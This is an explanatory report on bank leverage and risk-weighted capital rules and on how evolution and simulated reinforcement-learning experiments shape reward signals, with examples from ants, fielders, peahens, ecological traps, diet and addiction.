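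A leverage ratio removes the advantage of holding assets with low risk weights, but it lets a bank replace government bonds with risky loans without changing its ratio. If the minimum is 3%, a bank with $4 billion of capital can own up to $133 billion of assets, however risky they are. In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018) estimated that banks constrained by a leverage ratio increased their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets. The extra capital the rule required more than made up for the extra risk, so the banks became safer overall.

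The leverage ratio may also have predicted failure so well partly because most regulators weren't using it. Aikman and colleagues found that it worked less well for US banks, which already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis. Banks outside the US had less reason to improve their reported ratios. A measure's past accuracy can therefore overstate how well it will work once regulators require banks to meet it.

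Capital rules are harder to game when a bank must meet both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted ratio. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and must meet a 3% leverage ratio and an 8% risk-weighted ratio. The leverage ratio limits its total assets to $133 billion, however low their risk weights. The risk-weighted ratio limits its risk-weighted assets to $50 billion, so if the bank holds the full $133 billion, the average risk weight can't exceed 37.5%. The bank can still choose the riskiest assets within a category or report false risk estimates, but the leverage ratio limits how much it can gain by doing so.

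Large US banks still face both kinds of requirement in 2026, along with stress tests that estimate their losses in a severe recession. On September 30, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalized changes meant to make the capital requirements based on those tests less volatile. It also plans to finish its version of the latest Basel rules by the end of the year, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a report published on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The March proposal would lower capital requirements by about 5%, while an earlier version might have raised them by 20%.

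Small US banks can choose to meet a single leverage ratio instead of calculating risk weights. Regulators lowered the minimum for these banks on July 1, 2026. Yang's results suggest some caution, because risk weights helped predict which smaller banks would fail. But the minimum is still well above the one for large banks, and that margin may protect a small bank better than a more precise measure of its risks would.

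## Models and simulations of how evolution sets reward signals

Natural selection favors whatever leaves more surviving descendants, yet animals enjoy food, warmth and company for their own sake. This is puzzling because an animal could in principle want only descendants and treat food as a means to get them. People clearly want other things too. Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that people had fewer children as their incomes rose, and that they readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things.

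Economists have used mathematical models to try to explain how evolution sets reward signals, and computer scientists have let reward functions evolve in simulations. In both kinds of work, fitness means reproductive success or a score used in its place.

### Tastes instead of instructions

Economists call the scale on which an agent ranks outcomes its utility function, which acts as a reward function in these models. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) studies the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. A squirrel choosing between trees faces a similar problem. If it inherits the instruction "go to the oldest oak", it goes hungry in a year when that oak has no acorns. With an inherited scale that rates outcomes by the offspring they bring on average, it can try several trees and adapt quickly to whatever odds it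 finds. Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb using this scale is optimal for evolution and needs no beliefs about probabilities.

A scale can also be much shorter than a list of instructions. If a squirrel may come across any combination of ten foods, a list naming the best food in every combination needs 1,023 entries, while a scale needs ten numbers, one for each food. Those numbers also cover combinations that no ancestor met, which supports Sutskever's idea that simple signals can keep working in new situations.

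Vromen (2003) argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's evolutionary scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory, and that including these ideas gives a somewhat different picture of human behavior.

Offspring would be a poor signal to learn from because they arrive rarely. Suppose a new berry raises a squirrel's chance of raising a litter from 50% to 60%. To detect this reliably, the squirrel would have to try to raise nearly 400 litters on each diet. But it can taste sugar or fat at the first bite. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, credit Robson with this argument and add one of their own.

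### A bonus that corrects mistaken beliefs

In the model by Samuelson and Swinkels, an agent meets an opportunity, such as a meal, and takes it or leaves it. It then succeeds (lives long enough to reproduce) with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. The agent gets a rough sign of each probability and turns both signs into estimates with the same mental rule. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has an extra utility of y. The agent therefore eats when

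y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

Selection favors eating whenever the true p is greater than the true q. If the estimates were perfect, y should be zero, because a liking for food would only make the agent eat at the wrong times.

Suppose the agent overlooks the risk of famine and always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1. Without a bonus, it refuses a meal that would raise its chance of success by 0.05, because it expects a loss of 0.05. With a bonus of y = 0.1, it makes the right choice every time.

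The best bonus size depends on the agent's errors in borderline cases, which can differ from its average error. If the agent misjudges food only when it is starving and would eat anyway, a bonus does not change its behavior in those cases and causes mistakes in other cases.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is far harder for natural selection to give animals better beliefs than useful tastes. If animals that like carrots a little more do better, the taste spreads, however complicated the chemistry behind it. The taste is simple because it leaves out the reasons carrots are beneficial. Building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would take trial and error over vastly more possibilities. They estimate that a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and still be less useful than our tastes.

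The same model can also favor a more complicated reward. Hunting conditions change in ways an agent can see, so its beliefs about them are fairly reliable. Its beliefs about famine are less reliable, because famine can follow many years of plenty. An agent that gets a lot of pleasure from steak will hunt on days that are too dangerous, while one that gets little will too often pass up a steak already on the table.

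A second term solves this problem. Suppose eating a steak brings a bonus of 0.05 and leaving one within reach brings a penalty of 0.05. The pull toward eating is then 0.1 at the table but only 0.05 when the agent is deciding whether to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. On their account, temptation adjusts how far people follow their own beliefs, according to how reliable those beliefs tend to be, and is not an evolutionary mistake or a result of modern life.

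The result depends on the assumption that the agent uses one rule for all its estimates. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic if taken literally, but argue that any mind must process information coarsely compared with the variety of situations it meets. Their model explains why such rewards could evolve, but doesn't test whether the rewards actually evolved this way.

### Dividing the knowledge

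Rayo and Robson treat natural selection as an employer who chooses what an employee will enjoy. The employer knows facts that have stayed true over evolutionary time, such as that fatty food provides energy, while the employee knows local facts, such as where the prey is today.

If the employee knew everything, it would be enough to reward offspring. If the reward could depend on every detail of the situation, it could pay 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, but this would require an immense list. Rayo and Robson think humans are closest to a third case, in which people lack some of the long-term knowledge and their rewards can't depend on every local fact. They prove that, under certain conditions, this reward leads to the best choice given both kinds of knowledge:

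utility = offspring + a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the amount of one activity, such as eating fat, x₂ is the amount of another, and each a is a separate bonus or penalty. No term depends on two activities at once.

Of the results from these models, this one comes closest to proving that simple rewards are enough, but it is limited. The reward can still be complex, because each a can be a curve of any shape and every new activity adds a term. The result also assumes that more of one activity never makes another less useful. Two foods can easily violate this assumption, since a squirrel full of acorns gains less from hazelnuts.

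### A gauge with few marks

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explained why satisfaction might be relative and fade quickly. They assumed that happiness has upper and lower limits and that people can't distinguish options whose expected happiness is too similar.

Suppose a forager can feel ten levels of satisfaction and gathers between 400 and 500 nuts a week, depending on the place. If the levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 nuts, each covers 100, so the forager can't feel the difference between a place that yields 420 and one that yields 460. If they are spread from 400 to 500, each covers only ten nuts, and the difference is obvious. But if the forager then moves to a valley that yields 800 to 900 nuts, every place there produces the highest level of satisfaction, so the forager can't use that feeling to choose between them. The scale has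 to shift upward to make these places distinguishable, and as it does, the forager's delight fades.

In Rayo and Becker's model, the best gauge measures success against a benchmark that follows a person's own past and the success of similar people. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) also considers evidence that utility adapts and suggests why this might have evolved.

A moving benchmark makes a reward robust to some changes, since the forager can choose well in both valleys. But it is also more complex, because the brain has to track recent results and other people's success. A fixed reward for each nut would be simpler but would work worse under these assumptions.

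### A search inside a search

The computer scientists Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into one that a computer can answer. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of reward functions the learner could have. An environment is drawn at random, the learner lives in it with reward function r, and h is the history of that life. F(h) is the fitness of that history, E is the average over environments and lives, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average fitness. If R includes a reward for fitness itself, the optimal reward can't do worse than that one and may do better.

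The definition contains two searches. The slow outer search compares reward functions over whole lifetimes, as natural selection does over generations. In the fast inner search, the learner finds out how to get more reward within its lifetime.

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares the outer search to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. This feedback is an accurate measure of survival, but it gives only one yes-or-no result for perhaps billions of decisions. An inner search learns from much more detailed signals, though it may pursue the wrong goal. The outer search eventually removes learners with badly misleading rewards, but this may take many generations, so it offers little protection when the world changes quickly.

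### Hunger, thirst and two boxes

Singh and colleagues tried the definition in small grid worlds of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. In the first world, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry, but eating satisfies it for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water are in different corners in different environments, but they don't move during the agent's life of 75,000 steps.

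The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one gave the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. That row amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst.

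An agent rewarded only for eating can also learn to drink, but it has to discover that drinking in one corner leads to eating in another many steps later. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile at once. However, adding the penalty improved on the simpler reward only within a narrow range of sizes. When the penalty was too large, the agent put so much effort into avoiding thirst that it ate too little. This drawback of an extra reward term resembles the added error from estimating an extra weight in a regression.

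In the second world, two corners contain boxes. A closed box holds food, but once the agent opens it, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

The best of 54,000 reward functions in that version gave 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. A hungry agent lost only 0.01 in the moment after it opened a box, compared with 0.05 at other times, so in effect it got a small reward for opening boxes. It "played" with the empty boxes for the first half of its life and was ready when the food arrived, whereas an agent rewarded for fitness alone still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

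The winning reward also made the agent run between the boxes and eat from both. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent waited beside one box, which took about ten steps to close. Some other reward functions led the agent to keep the boxes open even more often, but it then didn't take the time to eat.

In both worlds, the reward captured what was the same in every environment, such as the usefulness of water, while the learner learned where things were. This suggests one way varied environments could keep rewards general. A reward for going to the northeast corner would help in some environments and hurt in others, so the outer search would reject it.

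### Rewards that make up for a weak learner

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives the clearest case of fitness being a bad reward. A simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one, and the bird can't see it until they share a square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

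The bird plans carefully, but its model of the world has a flaw. It assumes that what it sees now is all it needs to know, so it keeps no record of which corridors it has already checked. Its reward can combine eating with a novelty bonus:

novelty = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten.

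| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had found food before, so the bird got stuck. The novelty bonus kept the bird moving systematically through the corridors, and it caught a worm about every 24 steps, even though the bonus didn't correct the model.

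Singh and colleagues conclude that such rewards largely compensate for an agent's limits, including a short life. With enough time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method, a reward for fitness would be enough. Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis developed this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), showing that well-chosen rewards can make up for several common limits on what an agent can compute.

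So the best reward for one learner may be a poor one for another. If the bird could remember which corridors it had checked, it could do well with a reward only for eating, and a strong novelty bonus might send it on needless trips. This complicates the idea that emotions have lasted because they are simple, since the reward in the worm world included an extra term to make up for a weak learner. If people learn much better than their distant ancestors did, some of their inherited rewards may correct for weaknesses they no longer have.

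Engineers add extra rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. One well-known form doesn't change which behavior is best, so it wouldn't help a bird whose best plan for eating is itself the problem.

### Larger spaces and other agents

Singh and colleagues chose in advance which few facts a reward could depend on. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) removed most of this restriction by evolving small programs that calculate the reward. The method can in principle produce any computable function.

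In the hungry-thirsty world, a program whose only inputs were hunger and thirst did better than the best of the 3,240 reward functions, because it could use values between theirs. Adding the agent's position as an input slowed the search for about ten generations but led to a slightly better reward. Position may help because food and water are always in corners. Niekum then added two or four random inputs, which slowed progress relatively little.

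This is the best evidence in these simulations that selection can leave useless things out of a reward. It isn't evidence that selection favors short rewards, because performance improved when the reward could use more relevant inputs, and Niekum measured the programs' fitness, not their length.

Rewards can also depend on how others are doing. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) studied two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a reservoir, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain, so greedy picking destroys the supply.

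Each agent was rewarded for the apples it collected and also received a social reward from a tiny neural network, based on how well each player had done recently. The network had five inputs and two hidden units, for a total of 14 parameters, which evolved while the agents learned.

When each agent had its own reward network and random partners, selection favored selfish rewards. These agents scored no better in the game Cleanup than agents with no social reward, whose total score was about zero, and only moderately better in Harvest. Agents scored very well when cooperative agents played mainly with one another. They scored equally well with random partners when all five shared one reward network and the researchers selected networks by the group's total score.

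The complexity of the best evolved reward network depended on the game. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence, and it seemed to be enough for agents to find others' success rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complex reward, with two strong and opposite influences, perhaps to stop others from picking too many apples. The agents knew exactly how much reward the others were getting, so the simulations avoid the puzzle Sutskever raised about how a brain could detect social standing.

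### Evolution without a fitness score

In all these experiments, a researcher calculated fitness and selected the winners. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) instead simulated a population of 100 to 200 agents in which selection came from births and deaths. The agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving. Those with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each child inherited its parent's reward weights with small random changes and had to learn everything else from scratch.

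The reward had two weights, one for food and one for movement. After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, which would save energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns explore before they have found any food, though it may harm agents that already know how to forage.

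Two further experiments added a third weight, for a new type of food. In one, the food provided little energy, and its weight ranged from negative to positive. In the other, the food was poisonous and reduced the agents' energy, but its weight was still positive in most runs. The agents survived because their weight for normal food was higher.

As noted earlier, natural selection has to tune each inherited reward using noisy results. In these simulations, it reliably set the weight that mattered most, while the less important ones drifted. When food was very easy to find, even the food weight hardly grew. But the drifting weights didn't shrink to zero, and the agents ended up liking poison. Noisy selection alone doesn't seem to produce a short list of only useful rewards.

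Predators made the evolved rewards more varied. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, gave prey four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing other prey and seeing predators. A negative weight on seeing predators works like fear. Fear evolved in most prey under the standard conditions, but in two of the five runs, most prey evolved to like predators and to strongly like one another.

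In one run, the prey split into two lineages. One stayed in larger groups and had little fear, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more strongly. They coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful lineage became more common. Two different sets of rewards could therefore work in the same world, even with only four weights.

Fear didn't evolve when the researchers replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent each time it fell in. The weight on seeing pits became positive in all five runs in which the population survived, probably because uneaten food collected around the pits. An agent could survive several falls, so the result is consistent with Samuelson and Swinkels's suggestion that evolution makes people especially afraid of dangers they can't safely learn about. But the experiment is weak evidence about how animals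 come to fear some dangers by instinct and others by experience, because the reward formula contained no pain for falling and the agents therefore had no direct signal from which to learn caution.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when species evolve together, the best reward can also keep changing indefinitely, because each agent is part of the others' environment. They propose a fixed reward tied directly to the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, including copies in its relatives. In two simple worlds, agents that learned from this reward survived and reproduced better than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. The agents could learn from this reward because the simulation gave each one information about how its genes were faring, which no animal can observe.

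### Who made the rewards simple?

In most of these simulations, the researchers had already made the reward small before the search began:

| Simulation | What could vary in the reward | Environments used |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger and thirst (Singh and colleagues) | Four values | Random layouts of one world |
| Boxes (Singh and colleagues) | Seven values | Random layouts of one world |
| Worms (Singh and colleagues) | Two weights | Random worm positions in one world |
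| Reward programs (Niekum) | In principle, any program | Random layouts of one world |
| Apple games (Wang and colleagues) | 14 numbers | One game at a time, with changing partners |
| Food and movement (Kanagawa and Doya) | Two or three weights | The world in which the rewards evolved |
| Predators and prey (Kanagawa and Doya) | Four weights | The world in which the rewards evolved |

None of these experiments moved evolved rewards to a different kind of world to test whether simple ones transferred better than complex ones. Kanagawa and Doya ran a version in which the food kept moving between corners, but the rewards evolved under that change, so they were already fitted to it. A direct test would evolve short and long reward functions in the same world, freeze them, and let new learners use both in worlds with different foods or dangers. Each comparison would have to use the same type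 of learner, because a good learner could compensate for a bad reward.

The model by Samuelson and Swinkels suggests what might happen when the environment changes. Suppose famine disappears, so an agent that used to underestimate the benefit of eating by 0.1 now estimates it correctly. Its old bonus of 0.1 makes it eat even when eating lowers its chance of success by up to 0.1, but not when eating would lower it by more. An agent with no bonus would now choose perfectly, although it would have done worse before the change. In this model, the harm from an outdated reward depends on its size and on how often borderline cases come up, so many small bonuses could do less harm than one large one.

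## Observations of animals and people: rules of thumb in familiar and changed environments

Unlike the simulated agents, real animals often live in environments that people have changed by building roads, moving species between continents and making new kinds of food. For a few animals, biologists know the decision rule well enough to explain why it works in a familiar environment and how it can fail in a changed one.

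### How an ant measures a crack in a rock

*Leptothorax albipennis* is an ant about 3 millimeters long that lives in flat cracks in rocks. When a colony loses its nest, scouts look for a crack big enough for the whole colony, which may have 500 workers. A scout has to judge the area of an irregular floor, often in the dark.

Mallon and Franks (2000), in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, found that a scout seems to do this by crossing its own path. On its first visit it wanders around for about two minutes and leaves a scent trail that it can tell from other ants' trails. On its second visit it takes a different route and senses how often it meets the first one. In a small crack, the two paths cross more often. For two sets of randomly scattered lines,

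area = 2LS / (πN)

where L and S are the lengths of the two paths and N is the number of crossings. With paths of 700 and 500 millimeters, 300 crossings imply an area of about 740 square millimeters, and 600 crossings imply half that. The ant doesn't have to calculate any of this. If it always walks about the same distance on its first visit, it can simply reject a crack where the crossings come too fast.

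The researchers tested other explanations by offering colonies nests made from microscope slides. In 10 of 13 trials, colonies preferred a full-size nest to a half-size one with equally long walls, so they weren't measuring only the length of the walls. A barrier down the middle of a full-size nest, which makes an ant bump into things sooner, didn't deter them either.

In the best test, the researchers tried to make a half-size nest seem full-size to the ants. They covered its floor with a sheet that had holes over half its area, then pulled the sheet out after 15 minutes, removing about half of the scent trail. The scouts should then have met their old trail about as often as in a full-size nest. Eight of 20 colonies moved in, whereas only 1 of 16 had chosen a half-size nest in an earlier experiment. The numbers are small, but it's hard to see why the ants would make this mistake if they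 used some other rule.

Mugford and colleagues later showed that the rule can be accurate. According to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, halving the area multiplied the frequency of crossings by 1.96, close to the 2 that a perfect gauge would give. The rule also works for many shapes of floor. It fails when half the trail disappears between visits, but this probably doesn't happen much in rocks.

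The rule is short, but it relies on many biological abilities. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, points out that the ant has to walk, produce the scent, recognize it and remember how often it encountered it. Other cues can require less of the ant. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2005), in *Not everything that counts can be counted*, found that the ants seem to judge how many entrances a nest has by how light it is inside, without counting them.

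The colony's final decision is more complex than a scout's measurement. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe experiments in which even the least important feature of a nest could affect the choice. A weighted sum of the features fitted the colonies' choices better than a rule like take-the-best, probably because many scouts in effect vote at once, with varying enthusiasm, so the colony can't go through the features one by one.

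### Running to catch a ball

Seville Chapman proposed a rule for catching a baseball without calculating where it will land. The fielder watches the ball's angle above the horizon and runs so that the tangent of this angle rises at a steady rate.

Suppose a ball flies for 4 seconds at a horizontal speed of 20 meters per second, without air resistance, and comes down 80 meters away. After t seconds, its height above the fielder's eyes is 4.9t(4 − t) meters. A fielder standing where it will land is 20(4 − t) meters away horizontally, so the tangent is 4.9t/20, which rises steadily. Fielders standing elsewhere see something different:

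| Seconds after the hit | Standing at 80 m | Standing at 90 m | Standing at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 0.735 | 0.490 | 1.470 |

At 90 meters the rise slows down, so the fielder should run forward. At 70 meters it speeds up, so the fielder should run back. In a simpler version, the *gaze heuristic*, the fielder just keeps the angle constant, as the Frisbee-catching dog does. This works if the ball is already high and coming straight at the fielder. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer note that bats, birds, fish and insects also keep a constant angle to a moving target.

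The rules fielders use to catch a ball don't need estimates of its speed or the wind, because the fielder keeps correcting as the ball drifts. This feedback helps explain why the rules work for many different flights. But they depend on the ability to track a moving object against a messy background, which infants start to develop at two or three months and which programmers long found extremely difficult to reproduce.

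A fielder who follows one of these rules will also miss some balls that they could have caught by sprinting straight to the landing point. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that Chapman's rule doesn't explain how people judge whether they can catch a ball. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) deals with very high balls that even professionals misjudge. Strong backspin can make such a ball loop near the top of its flight, so a fielder following the rule runs first one way and then the other.

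It is also uncertain how far people rely on these rules. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had volunteers chase virtual soccer balls under gravity that was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. The volunteers' paths and timing fitted a model that predicts the landing point by assuming normal gravity and a normal ball, and keeps updating the prediction. Rules based only on the ball's image predicted different paths. However, the balls landed only 3 meters from where the volunteers started and disappeared for the last tenth of their flight, which may have encouraged the volunteers to predict.

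Fielders might combine both methods. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that treats catching as a problem of optimal control under uncertainty. The model might explain why people seem to follow different rules in different situations. If so, the simple rule describes well what fielders often do, but not everything they know.

### Do peahens count eyespots?

According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, the peahen also follows a simple rule, choosing the male with the most eyespots on his train. The evidence came from a park in England, where Marion Petrie, Tim Halliday and Carolyn Sanders (1991) found that in 10 of 11 observed courtships, the female mated with the male who had the most eyespots of those she had visited. Petrie and Halliday later cut 20 eyespots from some males' trains, and those males then mated less.

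In *Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains* (2008), Mariko Takahashi and colleagues reported that the number of eyespots didn't predict a male's mating success in 268 matings observed over seven years in Japan. Roslyn Dakin and Robert Montgomerie suggested a way to partly reconcile this result with findings that peahens do prefer more eyespots. In *Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely* (2011), they reported that males who had lost unusually many eyespots did badly, but the normal differences between males hardly mattered.

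Peahens may reject males with badly damaged trains and choose among the rest by some other criterion. The rule that they pick the male with the most eyespots has persisted in writing about heuristics, perhaps because it is easier to remember.

### Rules for a changeable world

In nature, food and danger vary, and current conditions are often a good guide to future ones. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014), argue that rules suited to such conditions can look irrational in a laboratory. For example, honeybees trained on a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only ever had 20%. A bee in a meadow that recently found something much better has some reason to go and look for it, but in the experiment the past contains no useful information.

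Another of their examples is optimism about predators. Suppose a squirrel must survive a whole season to breed, and half of all seasons are deadly. In a deadly season, caution raises its chance of survival only from 0.1% to 0.5%. In a safe season, a bold squirrel finds more food and has an 80% chance of surviving, compared with 60% for a cautious one. If the squirrel can't tell which kind of season it is in, its average chance is about 40% if it is bold and about 30% if it is cautious. Selection then favors squirrels that behave as if every season were safe. In a wood with steady, moderate danger, the same boldness could easily be a mistake.

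This supports the idea that variable environments produce general rules that err in particular places, but it doesn't show that the rules will be simple. The squirrel has one fixed level of boldness, while the bee has to remember what it found before. *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation* (Higginson, Fawcett and Houston, 2015) treats a rule's complexity as a balance, under selection, between the benefits and drawbacks of a more complex rule.

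Fawcett and colleagues also raise, as an open question, whether moods might be an efficient summary of recent experience that makes an animal more or less willing to take a risk. Such a mood would be simple and useful in many situations, much as Sutskever describes emotions.

Simple rules may be less useful to animals than to people. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer suggest that most animals are more specialized than humans, so their environments may be more predictable and they may gain less from rules that work everywhere. Some animals can also devote a lot of brain capacity to one important task, as small food-storing birds do with their remarkable memory for hiding places.

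### When a good cue goes bad

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that once led animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in *Beetles on the bottle* that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, and that one male kept trying while ants were biting him. The bottles were brown and shiny, like the females, and had small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do.

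Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects. Dry asphalt reflects this kind of light too, which is how György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics (1998) explained why mayflies lay masses of eggs on roads, where the eggs die. Solar panels attract insects in the same way, though Horváth and colleagues later found that dividing the panels with white lines makes them much less attractive.

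A second cue could protect the mayfly, but it might have been a waste before there were roads. Suppose the insect also requires damp air, which it detects over 80% of ponds and, wrongly, over 5% of roads. When all polarizing surfaces are ponds, this check only makes it pass up a fifth of them. If 60% of the surfaces are roads, a mayfly that uses polarization alone lays on water 40% of the time. For one that uses both cues, the ponds it accepts make up 32% of all surfaces and the roads it accepts make up 3%, so about 91% of its egg-laying is on water. The more complex rule is much more robust to this change, but it had little advantage for selection to favor beforehand.

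Some animals make several checks before they act. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe Niko Tinbergen's experiments on a wasp that hunts bees. Almost any smallish moving object gets the wasp's attention, even one that looks nothing like a bee. But the wasp then approaches from downwind to smell the object, and jumps on it only if the scent is right. Touch or taste may provide a further check. The wasp is very easy to fool at the first check, but a mistake there does it little harm.

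Nobody has a good estimate of how common ecological traps are. To establish one, a researcher has to show both that animals prefer a place and that they do worse there. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto reviewed the evidence on habitat choice in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* (2006). They found few convincing cases and concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. Robin Hale and Stephen Swearer noted in *Ecological traps* (2016) that most studies still compared a few patches of habitat close together, which gives little evidence of whether a trap threatens a whole population.

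It is equally hard to predict which species will escape. In *Evolution and behavioural responses to human-induced rapid environmental change*, Andrew Sih, Maud Ferrari and David Harris (2011) discuss why hundreds of species are declining while pests and city animals do better than ever. They think much depends on the conditions in which a species evolved, because those conditions shaped its responses to cues and its ability to learn new ones.

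In Australia, northern quolls and planigales start with much the same simple rule, which is to eat things that look like frogs, so both attack poisonous cane toads. Quolls, which are cat-sized marsupials, attack toads large enough to kill them and often die the first time. Planigales, their mouse-sized relatives, tend to eat small toads, get sick, survive and avoid toads afterward. The outcome depends on whether the animal can survive its first mistake and learn from it, not on the rule's simplicity. Jonathan Webb, Richard Shine and their colleagues taught some captive quolls to avoid toads by feeding them small dead ones laced with a chemical that causes nausea, and these quolls survived longer after release than untrained ones.

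### Hunger when food is everywhere

Hunger, one of the exceptions Sutskever granted in his interview with Patel, guides many people badly when food is abundant. According to the World Health Organization, 43% of adults were overweight in 2022, including 16% who had obesity.

In a controlled trial reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, and two weeks on minimally processed food, in random order. The two diets' meals, as offered, matched in calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they wanted.

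Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. On average, they gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other. Plenty of food was available in both periods, so abundance alone can't explain the difference. Their appetites led them to eat different amounts depending on the kind of food.

The trial was short and small, and it didn't identify which feature of the food was responsible. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in them had more calories per gram. Either could matter if people don't feel full until after they've finished eating.

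A 2025 trial found a less dramatic result. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health*, Samuel Dicken and colleagues delivered food to 55 adults in England who were overweight or had obesity. The participants lived at home and followed each diet for eight weeks. Both diets met the British guidelines for healthy eating. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed diet. They lost weight on the ultra-processed diet probably because it was healthier than what they usually ate.

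Hunger therefore seems to work fairly well with some modern diets and badly with others. It is also unclear how badly it has failed in evolutionary terms. Many of the illnesses that come with excess weight appear after people have had their children, so hunger can badly damage health while reducing reproduction much less.

### Addiction and the robustness of human values

Sutskever said that the human value function is very robust, "with a few exceptions around addiction". Most people who try an addictive drug don't become dependent on it, but a large minority do. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler (1994) estimated from a US survey that about 32% of people who had tried tobacco had become dependent on it at some point, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol.

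The environment also matters a great deal in addiction, even when the complexity of a person's reward system stays the same. Lee Robins and colleagues followed US soldiers who had served in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and easy to get. About a fifth of the soldiers became addicted there, but only around 5% of those were addicted again in their first year at home.

Asphalt doesn't change in response to the mayflies it fools, but companies that sell cigarettes or snacks can try many versions and keep the ones people buy most. Human drives therefore have to withstand deliberate optimization as well as environmental change. A drive that copes well with a new climate or a new job may still do badly against a product tuned to it.

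Sutskever's case for robustness rests largely on ordinary learning. His example is a teenager who can tell how well they are driving without a teacher's score, and is ready to drive after about ten hours. This is impressive, but a teenager's sense of danger isn't very reliable. US drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

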